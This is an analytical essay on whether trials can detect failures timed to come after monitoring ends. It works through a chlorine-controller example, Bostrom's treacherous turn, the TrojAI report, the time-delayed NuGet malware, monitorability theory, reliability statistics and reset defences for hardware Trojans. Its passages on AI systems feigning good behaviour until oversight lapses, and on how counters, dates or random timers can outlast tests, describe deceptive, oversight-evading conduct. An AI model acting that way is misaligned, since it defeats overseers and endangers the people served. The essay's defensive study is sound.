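# Whether any finite monitoring window can catch a generator willing to delay failure

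## The argument and the terms it needs

Deferred failure is failure that the maker of a thing has timed to happen after its users stop watching it closely. One form is the logic bomb, code that lies dormant until some condition holds, which is called a time bomb when the condition is a date. TechTarget's *logic bomb*, a dictionary entry, notes that such code can escape detection for months or even years. Writers on artificial intelligence similarly worry that a capable system might behave well through every test and badly afterwards. As a precaution in both settings, people run the new thing for a while and accept it if they see nothing wrong. How well does this precaution work against a maker who knows about the trial and is willing to wait?

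The *generator* is the person, organisation or AI system that produces the artifact. The *artifact* is the thing being monitored, such as a program, chip, machine or plan, which its users cannot fully check by reading it. The *monitoring window*, of length T, is the period during which users watch the artifact closely enough to notice a failure. A *trigger* is the condition that starts a deferred failure, which may be elapsed time, a date, an input or an event.

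The argument then runs in four steps.

1. The users cannot verify the artifact by reading it.
2. They therefore watch it at work for a time T.
3. The generator can make the artifact work until after T.
4. So a clean record up to T does not separate a good artifact from one with a deferred failure.

A good artifact and a treacherous one would both have produced the same clean record, so the record is not evidence for one over the other. This does not show that the artifact is bad, or even that it is at all likely to be. The argument holds whether T is 90 days or nine years, provided the generator can delay the failure for that long.

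The argument depends mostly on the assumption that the generator is willing to delay failure. To do so, the generator needs some idea of how long the trial will last and a trigger that will not go off early. It also needs a reason to prefer a late failure to an early one, or to none.

### A controller on trial

Suppose a water-treatment plant receives a controller designed by an AI system. The controller reads chlorine levels and flow rates and decides how much chlorine to inject. The plant puts it on a 90-day trial, with extra operators on shift and the old controller wired up and ready. Nothing goes wrong, and on day 91 the extra operators go home. The trial gives the controller a *tested age* of 90 days, which is the longest anyone has observed it work continuously from a fresh start.

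The example resembles current research. Monsia, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Chlorination in Water Distribution Systems via Surrogate-assisted Neuroevolution*, bred neural networks to inject chlorine at five points in a simulated distribution network, using readings from 17 monitoring points and two pipes. An evolutionary algorithm shaped both the wiring of each neural network and the strength of its connections, so no engineer wrote the rules that the selected networks follow. The team worked in simulation because nobody can experiment on a water system that people are drinking from, and each simulated run lasted three days. None of this suggests that their controllers hide anything, but it does show that the works would be accepting a controller whose makers know it by its performance.

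*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, guidance from the American and Australian cyber-security agencies CISA and ASD's ACSC, lists a general difficulty with AI in industrial plants. When people cannot follow how a model reaches its decisions, they struggle to diagnose its errors or audit it properly.

### Fixed and adaptive timing

Two quite different stories fit the claim that the generator can wait, and discussions of the subject often run them together.

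With fixed timing, the generator chooses the failure date before handing over the controller and cannot change it afterwards. A contractor who wants the chlorine to stop on day 200, for example, writes a counter that runs to 200. If the works happens to extend its trial to a year, the chlorine still stops on day 200, while the extra operators are on duty and the old controller is still connected. For any fixed date, then, some finite window is long enough. But nobody at the works knows how long that window is, and the contractor may have read the trial rules before choosing the date.

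With adaptive timing, the contractor or the controller itself can still observe the plant after delivery and time the failure to follow the end of close monitoring. The contractor may keep a remote connection to the plant, or the controller may be capable enough to pick up signs of who is watching, such as how often operators override it. Extending the trial to a year then only delays the failure until the second year. No finite window is long enough unless the generator misjudges when close monitoring has ended.

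A generator that delays failure may misjudge when to act. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) examines when a trained system with an objective of its own would have reason to feign good behaviour. One condition is that the system expects the threat of modification to end eventually, either because training ends or because of something the system itself does. That expectation can be wrong, and a system that mistakenly believes the threat has ended may act while people can still correct it.

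Confusing the two stories makes the four-step argument look stronger than it is, because it seems to describe a single threat that is both easy to build and immune to long trials. A fixed date is easy to build, since it needs a clock and a few lines of code. Only adaptive timing is immune to long trials, and it needs either a channel of information that inspectors can look for or an artifact with considerable powers of its own.

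### The treacherous turn

In AI writing the adaptive story goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who named it the "treacherous turn" in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), in a passage that also circulates as *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*. Researchers test a young AI in a sandbox, a closed environment, and let it out because the results are as good as they could be. The system cooperates while it is weak, then strikes "without warning or provocation" once it is strong enough. Bostrom's system waits for strength, whereas the generator in the four-step argument waits for the watching to end, which may happen at a different time. Bostrom's definition also doesn't require a plan. A system whose goal is to make its sponsor happy might please him in ordinary ways until it works out that electrodes in his brain would work better. *Scheming AIs* (2023) points out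 that Bostrom's definition therefore covers early good behaviour that was never strategic, while the definition in LessWrong's *Treacherous Turn* requires pretence. Only the version with pretence is a deferred failure, because in the other nobody has arranged a later failure at the time of the trial.

There is a little experimental evidence. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) proposed trojans, hidden behaviours that someone plants in a model, as a small-scale way to study treacherous turns. The evaluation team of TrojAI, an American intelligence research programme on trojans, tried to produce a treacherous turn. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team trained agents by trial and error in simple environments that contained a stand-in for the observer and rewards that favoured turning. No treacherous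 turn arose from this training, but that is only weak evidence about far more capable systems. The team could easily plant one by tampering with the training data or by having the agent imitate examples. This bears directly on the claim that a generator can delay failure, at least when the generator is a person who controls training.

### Other failures that come late

Many things work for 90 days and then fail without anyone having planned it. A dosing pump, for example, can fail because its seals wear out. Engineers describe such wear with a *hazard rate*, the probability per unit of time that something that has not yet failed will fail. For parts that wear out, this rate rises with age. AI models have a similar problem called drift. CISA and ASD's ACSC explain that a model may lose accuracy over time as it encounters data unlike its training data. Neither wear nor drift depends on whether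 anyone is watching. Operators who have seen older pumps of the same type fail can estimate when a new one will.

Suppose a rare bug makes the controller mishandle a combination of flow and temperature that has a one-in-thirty chance of occurring on any given day. The bug has about a 5% chance of staying hidden throughout a 90-day trial, so a clean trial is good evidence against it. The same trial is poor evidence against a one-in-a-thousand fault, but a longer trial would provide better evidence. By contrast, the hazard of a deferred failure is zero or close to it throughout the window, because the generator has timed the failure to come after the window ends.

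Another related case is the artifact that recognises a test and misbehaves outside it from its first day of use. Volkswagen's diesel cars detected the conditions of an emissions test, ran cleanly for its duration and polluted on the road. A controller built like that would dose correctly during the inspector's test sequence and underdose on ordinary nights. The remedy is to watch ordinary operation, preferably without announcing it, and a 90-day trial in live service might well expose the cheat in its first week. A deferred failure would survive the same trial, since the controller doses correctly on ordinary nights too. The two cases overlap when an adaptive artifact recognises the whole period of monitoring as one long test. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) describes an AI system that behaves well while people monitor it, as Volkswagen's cars did during tests, and misbehaves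 once they have stopped.

A system may also pass sincerely and change later. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) considers an AI that intends, during its evaluation, to behave well indefinitely, but whose intentions shift as it learns after deployment. Even a perfect reading of that system on acceptance day would have found no plan to fail. The TrojAI programme found a related problem in ordinary models. Reese and colleagues report "natural" trojans, weaknesses that nobody planted and that come from false shortcuts in the training data, such as always associating cows with grass. Such a weakness is only a bug at the time of the trial, but an attacker who later discovers it can exploit it much like a planted trigger.

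### Nine NuGet packages

A case that came to light in November 2025 shows deferred failure in working code. NuGet is the public registry from which programmers on Microsoft's .NET platform download packages of ready-made code. In 2023 and 2024, someone using the alias shanhai666 published twelve packages there, nine of which contained destructive code and three of which were harmless. The nine had been downloaded 9,488 times when the security company Socket exposed them in *9 Malicious NuGet Packages Deliver Time-Delayed Destructive Payloads* (Pandya, 2025).

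The packages worked as described. Pandya puts the share of working code at 99%, with about 20 malicious lines among thousands. In the database packages, those lines ran at every query and compared the current date with a stored one. They did nothing until the stored date had passed, after which each query would have a one-in-five chance of killing the whole application with no error message. The stored date was 8 August 2027 in one package for SQL Server, and 29 November 2028 in the packages for PostgreSQL and SQLite and in an alternative version for SQL Server.

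The Hacker News (2025) lists when each package last changed, which allows those dates to be compared with a 90-day trial. MCDbRepository last changed on 5 June 2024, and its trigger was set for August 2027. A company that began a trial on the day of that change would have finished it 1,069 days before the trigger. SqlUnicornCore last changed on 26 October 2024 and was set for November 2028, so the equivalent gap is 1,405 days. Both are plain examples of fixed timing, since the trigger dates would arrive even if the author had forgotten the packages.

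One package, Sharp7Extend, broke the pattern by killing processes immediately, again with a one-in-five chance per operation. It would have stopped doing so on 6 June 2028. The package targeted software that communicates with Siemens industrial controllers, which run equipment such as pumps and valves. It also waited 30 to 90 minutes after each start and then made 80% of write commands fail silently, so the software appeared to send instructions that the machine never received. An installation check would end before these write failures began, but 90 days of attentive use would reveal them.

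Pandya argues that the random element would make sabotage look like chance crashes or faulty hardware. That seems doubtful for busy systems, because by the report's own figures an online shop with 100 queries a minute would go down about three seconds after the trigger date. Staff turnover would probably have protected the attacker better. Pandya also notes that by 2027 or 2028 the developers who installed the packages in 2024 will have moved on to other projects or companies, and nobody will remember where the code came from.

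Reading the code, not waiting for a failure, exposed the packages. *Nine NuGet packages disrupt DBs and industrial systems with time-delayed payloads* (Paganini, 2025) reports that Socket's AI scanner flagged Sharp7Extend, and that the code of one database package contained its trigger date as plain numbers for year, month and day. Socket published its findings 21 months before the earliest trigger date. The case therefore supports the claim that a generator can easily defer failure far beyond any normal trial, but it does not satisfy the premise that users cannot verify the artifact by reading it. Users could have done so, though hardly anyone reads thousands of lines of a library that works.

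A package discovered later on the same registry used a condition as its trigger instead of a date, as these packages did. The Hacker News' *Trojanized Newtonsoft.Json Fork Hides Game-Rigging Code in a Working Library* (2026) describes a doctored copy of a popular library, downloaded about 1,200 times, whose hidden code could rig results only on servers running one betting company's game, and only after a random delay. Anyone else could have tested it for ten years and seen only a working library. Researchers again found the mechanism by analysing the code.

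A neural network does not contain twenty lines that a reader could find. Reese and colleagues report that trojans in AI models stay dormant during normal testing, that statistical inspection of a model's internal numbers is much less effective on large models, and that defenders cannot be certain a model is clean even after finding and treating a trojan. The premise about reading is therefore much harder to avoid for an artifact like the water controller. Where reading is not enough, users have four responses left: monitoring that never ends; *recertification*, a repeated examination that the artifact must pass to stay in use; *expiry*, a built-in limit that ends operation unless someone actively renews permission, together with a *kill switch* that stops the artifact on command; and *retained reversibility*, keeping the ability to remove the artifact and return to what came before with bearable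 losses.

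## What a clean observation period shows

The works in the chlorine example needs a controller that always keeps the chlorine above a safe minimum. Suppose an instrument records once a minute whether the level is safe. If the controller ran forever, these records would form an endless sequence, which computer scientists call a *trace*. A trial gives the works only the beginning of one trace, called a *prefix*, from which it has to judge the whole trace.

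### Safety properties

"The chlorine never falls below the minimum" is a *safety property*, a requirement that something bad never happens. *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor, 2026) uses a standard definition, under which every trace that violates a safety property has a finite prefix that proves the violation. This is called a *bad prefix*, and no continuation of it can satisfy the property. If the chlorine drops too low at 3.14 a.m. on day 40, the record up to 3.14 is a bad prefix, whatever the controller does afterwards.

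A *good prefix* is a finite record after which every possible continuation meets the requirement. If the works knows nothing about what the controller can and cannot do, the chlorine requirement has no good prefix, because a failure could follow any clean record in the next minute. *An Operational Guide to Monitorability* (Aceto, Achilleos and colleagues, 2019) makes the general point that an observer can determine from a program's behaviour so far that it has violated a safety property, but in general cannot determine that it satisfies one. This holds whether the generator is honest or treacherous.

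A requirement can be worth monitoring even if nobody will ever confirm it. Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, calls a requirement *monitorable* if, whatever the observer has seen so far, some finite continuation would produce a definite verdict. Bollig's monitor outputs true, false or a question mark. All safety properties are monitorable, but for a controller with no violations the monitor outputs a question mark on days 1, 90 and 9,000. Calling the chlorine requirement monitorable therefore means only that a violation can still be detected. The works may still wait for ever without a verdict.

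Amjad and colleagues also define a much stricter standard, *strong monitorability*, under which every trace must yield a definite verdict after a finite time. They prove that a requirement meets this standard only if finite records can both refute it whenever it is false and confirm it whenever it is true. "The chlorine never falls below the minimum in the first 90 days" qualifies. A drop on day 40 refutes it, and a clean record at the end of day 90 confirms it permanently. The trial therefore settles this requirement completely, but the requirement covers only the first 90 days.

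Some requirements are even harder to monitor than the chlorine one. Amjad and colleagues give the example of a system that must eventually acknowledge every request. No monitor can ever reach a verdict on this requirement, because any finite record can continue in a way that satisfies it or violates it. An acknowledgement that has not come today may come tomorrow. If a works wrote "the controller shall eventually respond to every alarm" into its acceptance terms, the generator could fail in a way that no finite record would expose. Replacing "eventually" with "within ten minutes" would make the requirement a safety property, and any record showing an alarm unanswered for more than ten minutes would be a bad prefix.

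All this assumes an observer who has to allow for every conceivable trace. Bollig also describes a system whose possible behaviours the observer knows. It emits routine signals for some time, then either an error signal or a recovery signal, and after that only routine signals forever. While the observer sees only routine signals, the verdict on "no error ever occurs" is a question mark. Once the recovery signal arrives, the verdict becomes true, because the observer knows that no error can follow it. A finite record is then enough to prove a claim about an infinite future. Engineers with an accurate model can even do without observation. *Model checking*, the exhaustive analysis of a model's possible runs, can establish that all of them meet a requirement before anyone switches the system on. The works' difficulty therefore comes from not knowing which traces this controller can produce,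 rather than from the length of the future itself.

### The order of the quantifiers

"No finite window is long enough" can mean two things, depending on whether one picks the window or the artifact first.

- For every window T, there is an artifact that works throughout T and fails afterwards.
- There is an artifact that, for every window T, works throughout T and fails afterwards.

For any finite monitoring window, a generator can produce an artifact that fails only after the window ends. A counter could trigger the failure after 91 days for a 90-day window, or after nine years and a day for a nine-year window. But no single artifact with a fixed failure date can pass every finite window, since a long enough window always contains that date. An artifact that worked throughout every finite window would never fail, because every day lies inside some window.

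The stronger claim is possible only under adaptive timing, where the failure date depends on T, such as day T + 10. Suppose two identical controllers run in identical plants, and the extra operators leave one plant on day 90 but stay in the other for a year. If both controllers have received exactly the same inputs up to day 100, they will do the same thing that day, or have the same odds of failing if chance plays a part. A failure on day 100 is therefore as likely in the plant where the extra operators would see it as in the one they have left. An artifact cannot distinguish two plants that give it identical inputs, just as users in the four-step argument could not distinguish two artifacts with identical records. It can defeat every window only if its inputs differ between the watched plant and the unwatched one.

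Random timing falls between these cases. Suppose the controller works perfectly for a year and then has a one-in-a-thousand chance each day of starting its deferred failure. No window is certain to catch the failure, but a trial that runs 1,000 days past the first year leaves only a 37% chance that it is still to come, and one that runs 3,000 days past leaves 5%. The works can make this chance as small as it likes if it can wait long enough, but not if the controller can detect when monitoring has stopped.

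What about a generator that is willing to delay for ever? Its artifact never fails, and for the users such an artifact is as good as an honest one. To do harm, the generator has to choose a finite delay. The danger lies in a delay that is finite but has no bound known to the users. If the works knew that the trigger could not lie beyond day 400, it would run a 401-day trial and be done. (An artifact with little memory and no outside clock comes with a bound of this kind, because it can only count so far.)

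Bollig gives a small example of a delay that is always finite but has no upper bound. A system emits routine signals, and at some point a hidden error may occur. The routine signals then continue for an arbitrary but finite time before the system switches permanently to a warning signal, so every error is eventually revealed. But however many steps an observer waits, some faulty run emits only routine signals for longer. In a variant where the warning always comes two steps after the error, a short fixed wait is enough. The works is in the position of the first example's observer if the hidden error is the planting of a trigger and the warning is the day the chlorine stops. It could be sure that any deferred failure would eventually appear, but there would be no day on which it could safely stop looking.

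### What no general procedure can decide

The works would not need to wait if a program could take a complete description of the controller and determine whether it will ever fail. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, proves that no such program can work for every possible agent. Most of the paper is about building *corrigibility* into AI systems, that is, making them stay open to correction and shutdown, but the impossibility result concerns agents that an attacker has altered. Given full descriptions of an agent and its environment, the program must determine whether there is any chance that the agent will ever violate corrigibility.

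Nayebi's proof reduces this question to the halting problem. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can decide, for every program, whether that program eventually finishes or runs forever.

1. Suppose that a perfect safety checker exists.
2. Take any program P. Build an agent that performs one forbidden act if P finishes and otherwise sits idle.
3. Place this agent in a dummy environment and ask the checker whether it will ever misbehave.
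4. A "yes" means that P finishes, and a "no" means that P runs for ever.
5. The checker has now solved the halting problem, which is impossible. So there is no perfect safety checker.

The agent in step 2 is itself an artifact with a deferred failure, triggered when the calculation P finishes. If P finishes, the delay is finite, but no general method can calculate an upper limit on it from the text of P. Running P for that long would show whether it ever finishes, which no general method can do. The proof therefore relies on the same feature as the quantifier analysis, a finite delay with no known bound. It also applies to more than observation, because Nayebi's checker can read the agent's full description. This gives some support to the premise that users cannot verify an artifact by reading it, at least if they require one method that works for every artifact.

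This result rules out a single procedure that is right about all agents in all environments. A particular controller may still be safe, and someone may be able to prove it. For example, a controller that looks up each dose in a printed table of flow rates and chlorine readings cannot run a program P, and an engineer can check every row. Plenty of useful designs lie between that table and a general-purpose computer, and for many of them someone can determine whether they are safe.

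Nayebi lists three ways to deal with the result: restrict agents to a class for which the question is decidable, accept statistical guarantees, or rely on layers of incentives, detection and response. Nayebi thinks people are unlikely to choose the first in practice. That seems right for general-purpose assistants, since buyers want them for open-ended tasks, but it is less convincing for a chlorine controller. The works could refuse any design outside a checkable class, though it would give up whatever a more flexible design would have done better.

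The question also becomes manageable over a limited period. Nayebi shows that a checker can efficiently test whether an agent misbehaves within its first H steps, for any H that is not too large relative to the length of the descriptions, and calls such short horizons a "decidable island". The checker simulates the agent for H steps many times and estimates how often it misbehaves. The check can also reveal only "safe" or "unsafe" to the person running it, so a manufacturer could submit to it without giving away the design.

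For deferred failure, though, the horizon H has the same limit as a monitoring window, because an agent whose trigger lies at step H + 1 passes. The simulations also have a weakness within the horizon. Nayebi defines a safe agent as one with zero probability of misbehaving by step H, but the test in the proof returns "safe" whenever the estimated share of bad runs is below a quarter. An agent that misbehaved in one run out of twenty would usually pass. A stricter threshold and more runs would help, and how many runs it takes to detect a rare failure is a statistical question.

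### Failures at a constant rate

A clean record is evidence that ordinary faults are rare. Suppose the controller has the same probability q of failing on any given day, independently of other days. The chance of n clean days in a row is then (1 − q)ⁿ. If q is 1%, the chance of 300 clean days is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. After 300 clean days the works can therefore claim with 95% confidence that the daily failure rate is below 1%, meaning that if the rate were 1% or more, a record this good would occur less than one time in twenty.

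The 95% upper bound on the daily failure rate is about 3 divided by the number of clean days. A 90-day trial gives a bound of about 3.3% a day, and at that rate a controller would fail about once a month. So the works' trial is rather weak evidence even when nobody is hiding anything.

Testing takes impractically long for systems that must almost never fail. Butler and Finelli (1991), in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, looked at software that controls things like aircraft and nuclear reactors, which is usually required to have a failure probability between one in ten million and one in a billion for a mission of one to ten hours. In their example, a system that just meets a requirement of one in a billion for a ten-hour mission runs for about ten billion hours on average before it fails. A team testing a single copy should therefore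 expect to wait 1,141,550 years for the first failure, or 114 years if it tests 10,000 copies at once. Butler and Finelli remark that the cost of such systems rarely allows more than ten copies. Even after that wait, one failure would give only a very rough estimate of the failure probability.

Repairing faults as testing uncovers them and then extrapolating the improvement doesn't help much. Butler and Finelli tried this with published data on six programs, assuming that the trend continued perfectly and that testing ran a thousand times faster than real operation. Finding just the last fault that had to be removed would have taken between 19 and 66 years, depending on the program.

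Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain why the effort grows so quickly. They followed a command and control system through testing and estimated its mean time to the next failure as engineers removed faults. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, this estimate rose from 289 to 1,054 units of running time, a factor of about 3.6, while total testing time rose by a factor of nearly twelve. Faults that cause frequent failures show up early, and those left over rarely do. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of execution. Littlewood and Strigini stress that better mathematics would not remove the problem, because a record of failures contains so little information.

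These results concern software that was not built to defer failure, and they rest on assumptions that a deferred failure breaks. Butler and Finelli's calculation assumes that the probability of failure is the same for every input. Their footnote adds that if the probability changes with time, testers have to estimate it separately for each point in the mission, which takes even more testing. Deferral is an extreme case, since the probability may jump from almost zero to almost one at the trigger. Littlewood and Strigini likewise call the techniques sophisticated forms of extrapolation and warn that their predictions succeed only when future failures resemble those already observed. A generator that defers failure makes its later behavior differ from what testers observed, so the extrapolation fails.

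Running more copies does not make up for a lack of time when elapsed time triggers the failure. If failures come at a constant rate, 300 controllers running for one day provide as much evidence as one controller running for 300 days. With a time trigger, the 300 controllers provide hardly any evidence, because each has run for only one day and would pass even with a counter set to day two. A manufacturer that reports ten million hours of fleet operation may have no unit that has run for more than a year.

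The same applies to another common way of making systems more reliable, in which separate teams write three versions of a program and the versions vote on each output. Butler and Finelli calculate that if each version fails once in a million runs and the versions fail independently, a voting system that runs once a second has about a one-in-a-hundred-million chance of failing in a given hour. Without independence, the chance could be anywhere from zero to about 1%. Butler and Finelli worry that separate human teams may make similar mistakes. A single generator that writes all three versions can give them the same trigger, so that they all fail together and the vote doesn't prevent the chlorine from stopping.

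### How far a clean record should change one's mind

How much, then, should a clean trial reduce the suspicion that a controller contains a deferred failure? Let p be the probability, before the trial, that the generator has built one in. Let S be the chance that, if it has, the trigger lies beyond the monitoring window. To keep things simple, suppose that a good controller always passes. By Bayes' rule,

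P(deferring | clean) = pS / (pS + 1 − p).

Out of 10,000 controllers with p = 1%, 100 contain a deferred failure. If S = 0.9, 10 of these fail during the trial and 90 pass, along with all 9,900 good ones. Controllers with a deferred failure then make up 90 of the 9,990 that pass, or about 0.9%. If S = 1, none fail during the trial and the share stays at 1%.

| Chance that the trigger lies beyond the window (S) | Probability of a deferred failure after a clean trial, starting from 1% |
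|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 0.9 | 0.9% |
| 0.5 | 0.5% |
| 0.1 | 0.1% |
| 0 | 0% |

The ordinary one-in-thirty bug from earlier has a 5% chance of staying hidden throughout the 90-day trial, so a clean trial would cut a 1% suspicion of that bug to about 0.05%, a factor of twenty. The same trial would reduce suspicion of a generator that delays failure by only a tenth or not at all.

Both p and S describe what an assessor is entitled to believe. *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture*, a book chapter on assessing critical systems, distinguishes the actual chance that a system will fail dangerously, which is generally unknown, from the probability an assessor can estimate from the evidence. A controller with a counter that triggers failure on day 200 is certain to survive a 90-day trial, but an assessor who doesn't know about the counter still has to choose a value for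 S.

S depends on the window and on what the generator knows about it. If the assessor thinks the trigger is equally likely to fall on any of the first 1,000 days, S is 0.91 for a 90-day trial, 0.5 for a 500-day trial and zero for a 1,000-day trial. If the generator has read the trial rules, S is close to 1 for a window of the announced length, though it may be lower if the works extends the trial without warning. The dates a generator would choose depend on what it gains by waiting. If an artifact can reliably tell when monitoring has stopped, S is close to 1 however long the window is. As in the quantifier analysis, lengthening the window reduces S to zero for a fixed trigger date but not for adaptive timing.

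When S is 1, the trial leaves the probability unchanged. Two people who began with suspicions of 1% and 20% still hold them afterward, so the trial cannot settle their disagreement. They would have to argue instead about the generator's goals, who controls it, and what it could have hidden in this design.

The assumption that honest controllers always pass is too generous, and without it a clean trial can *raise* the probability of a deferred failure. Suppose an honest controller has only an 80% chance of a clean trial, because new equipment has early faults, while a generator planning a deferred failure makes sure its controller runs flawlessly. With p = 1% and S = 1, a clean trial raises the probability of a deferred failure from 1% to about 1.25%. This requires the treacherous controller to be better made than the average honest one. If it has the same early faults, the probability stays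 at 1%. The increase is small, and nobody should reject a controller for working well, but it is a reason not to treat a spotless record as reassurance about the generator's motives.

### The objection from induction

A sceptic might reply that none of this is unique to deferred failure. No finite number of observations proves a claim about the whole future. This is the problem of induction, which philosophers usually trace to David Hume, and it applies to bridges, medicines and tomorrow's sunrise as much as to chlorine controllers. People still cross bridges. If the four-step argument shows that trials are worthless, it seems to show that all experience is worthless, so it is probably flawed.

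The sceptic is right about the logic. "It never fails" has no good prefix, meaning that no finite observation can prove it, and this is true of a pump as well as a Trojan horse, regardless of anyone's intentions. If the impossibility of proof were the only reason to worry about deferred failure, the problem would not be new.

But the case also rests on the probabilities, and there the pump and the generator differ. Littlewood and Strigini describe an ordinary program as starting with a finite number of faults, which its users then meet "in a purely unpredictable fashion". Those faults exist before anyone plans the trial, and its length does not affect when they cause failures. That is why 300 clean days bound an ordinary failure rate, and why more clean days bound it more tightly. A generator that knows the trial rules can time its failure to suit the trial, and the failure date then depends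 on the trial's length.

An accidental fault can appear as late as a deliberate one. An honest programmer may use a counter that overflows after 200 days and stops the controller, and this fault would pass a 90-day trial just as delayed sabotage would. The difference is that the saboteur chooses the date to fall after the trial. If the works moved to a 250-day trial, the overflow would still come on day 200, whereas a generator that had read the new rules before delivery would have picked a later day.

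To apply any of this, the works has to judge whether the controller is a generator that would delay failure, and it cannot establish that by watching the controller. The judgement rests on an assumption about the future that cannot be proved, but other evidence bears on it. This makes it easier to deal with than Hume's problem, where every further piece of evidence is another observation of the past and raises the same doubt. If the works accepts ordinary inductive reasoning about everything else, it can find out who would profit from a failure, what the manufacturer knew about the trial, and whether the controller has any means of tracking the date. An inspector who opens the cabinet and establishes that the controller has no clock, no outside connection and no memory that lasts from one day to the next has good reason to put S far below 1 for a trigger based on elapsed time, and could do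 so on the first day of the trial.

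## How a failure can be timed, and how resets and inspection prevent it

To fail on day 200 and not before, the chlorine controller needs something that differs between day 200 and the days before it. It can keep a count by adding one to a stored number every minute. It can read the date from a built-in clock or the plant's network. Or it can respond to an outside cue other than the date, such as a message from the contractor.

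A controller that times its failure by counting must keep the count in memory that nobody clears. A controller that reads the date needs to store only the date of the failure, as most of the nine NuGet packages did. A controller that fails on receiving a message needs no record of time, but someone must be able to send it the message after delivery.

Chips are a good example because their designers can list every bit of memory in them, and have a strong reason to inspect it, since a finished chip can't be patched like a program. In *Bomberman*, Trippel, Shin and colleagues (2021) study *hardware Trojans*, which are malicious changes to a chip's design, and sort them by trigger. A *ticking timebomb* gets closer to triggering the longer the chip runs without a reset. A *cheat code* triggers when particular data arrives. Cheat codes allow adaptive timing because the attacker can choose when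 to send the data, but the attacker needs a way to get it to the chip, and some machines have no network connection. A timebomb's timing is fixed, but it needs very little circuitry and no contact with the attacker after delivery. Trippel and colleagues regard it as the worst Trojan that someone can write into a design.

### The price of a longer delay

A counter with b bits can hold 2ᵇ different values, so if it advances by one at each step, it starts again after 2ᵇ steps. Most modern chips take about a billion steps, or *cycles*, per second (1 GHz). At that speed, a 40-bit counter starts again after about 18 minutes and a 64-bit counter after about 584 years.

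Designers test a chip in simulation before they have it made. Suppose a test covers ten million cycles, which the real chip would run in a hundredth of a second. A failure at the end of the 40-bit count would come after about 110,000 times as many cycles. Running the test longer is a poor solution because simulators are far slower than chips. A simulator that runs 1,000 cycles per second would take about 35 years to reach the end of the count.

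A generator can lengthen the delay more easily than users can lengthen the trial. Each bit added to the counter doubles the delay, so users must double the length of the trial to keep up. If the chlorine controller counts minutes, 17 bits take it to day 91, just past the end of the 90-day trial, and 21 bits take it to almost four years. To extend the trial to two years, the works would have to pay for another 21 months of extra operators, while the generator would need only four more bits to outlast it.

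### When a clean run is enough

Limited memory does, at least in principle, bound how long users need to watch. A machine is deterministic if its present state fully determines its next one. A deterministic machine with b bits of memory and no inputs has only 2ᵇ possible states (eight if it has three bits), so within 2ᵇ steps it must return to an earlier state, and from there it repeats the same loop forever. Every state it will ever enter therefore appears in the first 2ᵇ steps. If users see no failure in those steps, there will never be one.

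This is a good prefix as defined earlier, a finite record that proves a claim about the whole future. It exists because the users know, independently of the record, how much the machine can remember.

The bound is rarely short enough to use. A test of ten million cycles is long enough only for machines with at most 23 bits of memory. One of the processors that Trippel and colleagues analyse has 32 general-purpose registers, which hold the numbers the processor is working on. If each holds 32 bits, the registers alone hold 1,024 bits, so the bound is at least 2¹⁰²⁴ cycles, a number with 309 digits. Users who can read the machine's entire memory may stop as soon as any state repeats, which can happen much earlier. But a machine with a running counter cannot repeat a state until the counter repeats a value.

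Real machines also have inputs. The chlorine controller might be in the same internal state on two different days but behave differently because it receives different flow readings. A complete test would have to combine every state with every possible reading. If one of the inputs is the date, the controller can use it to fail on day 200 without an internal counter. The argument also fails for a machine that makes random choices, because it can return to an old state and then take a new path.

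### Resetting before the tested age

Waksman and Sethumadhavan (2011), in *Silencing Hardware Backdoors*, work around the problem without lengthening the test. They accept that no finite test can exclude a timed failure, so after the test they limit how long each part of the chip can run before it is reset. A *reset* returns an artifact to its starting state, so that it keeps no record of how long it has been running.

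1. Testers run each unit of the chip from power-on for N cycles and find nothing wrong. N is then the unit's tested age.
2. A counter inside the unit could still trigger a failure at cycle N + 1, however large N is.
3. The finished chip therefore cuts the power to each unit before N cycles have passed. The unit loses everything it has stored, including any count.
4. The unit starts again from the state in which the testers started it, so it never runs continuously for longer than they have seen it run.

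In their example N is 2²⁰ cycles, or about a million, so a chip running at 1 GHz would reset roughly every millisecond. Each reset would return a 40-bit counter to zero when it was only about a millionth of the way through its count.

In the four-step argument, users could only compare the length of the window with the length of the delay. Resets add a third length, the time the artifact runs without interruption, which users can control without knowing whether there is a counter or how far it counts.

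Frequent resets are useful only if they don't destroy work in progress. Many units in a chip take an input, apply a function and pass on the result, so they have nothing to lose between tasks. If a unit does need to remember something, the chip stores it outside the unit and restores it after the reset. An attacker might try to carry the count across resets in this stored data. Waksman and Sethumadhavan answer that the testers check whatever the unit sends out, so a unit that hid a count in its stored data would already give wrong results during the test. This works only if the specification fixes every stored bit. If several values would count as correct, the testers cannot tell whether the choice between them carries information about time.

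Waksman and Sethumadhavan combined resets with defences against cheat codes, such as scrambling data on its way into a unit so that a code arrives in an unrecognisable form. The combined techniques slowed the processor by less than 1% on average on a standard set of benchmark programs.

After watching the controller for 90 days, the water works could likewise restore it to its factory state every 60 days. A counter set to trigger on day 200 would then never reach that day. But the method depends on several conditions, each easier to meet in a chip than in a treatment plant.

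The controller must have no memory that survives the reset. Inside a chip, memory that keeps its contents without power requires a different manufacturing process, so an engineer would probably notice it. An industrial controller normally has a disk or a settings chip, which the works would have to wipe or replace. Imeson, Nejati and colleagues (2016) report in *Non-Deterministic Timers for Hardware Trojan Activation* that timers with a random element work with only a few bits of such memory, and that no countermeasure they knew of could practically detect or disable them.

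The works must also be able to trust whatever carries out the reset. If the reset button only sends a request to software that the generator wrote, that software can restart the screen without resetting the count. Cutting the power at the wall and loading a clean copy from the works' own store would be safer. The clean copy must also have behaved correctly during its first 60 days, because every reset repeats them. A controller that underdoses on day 30 will do so again 30 days after each reset.

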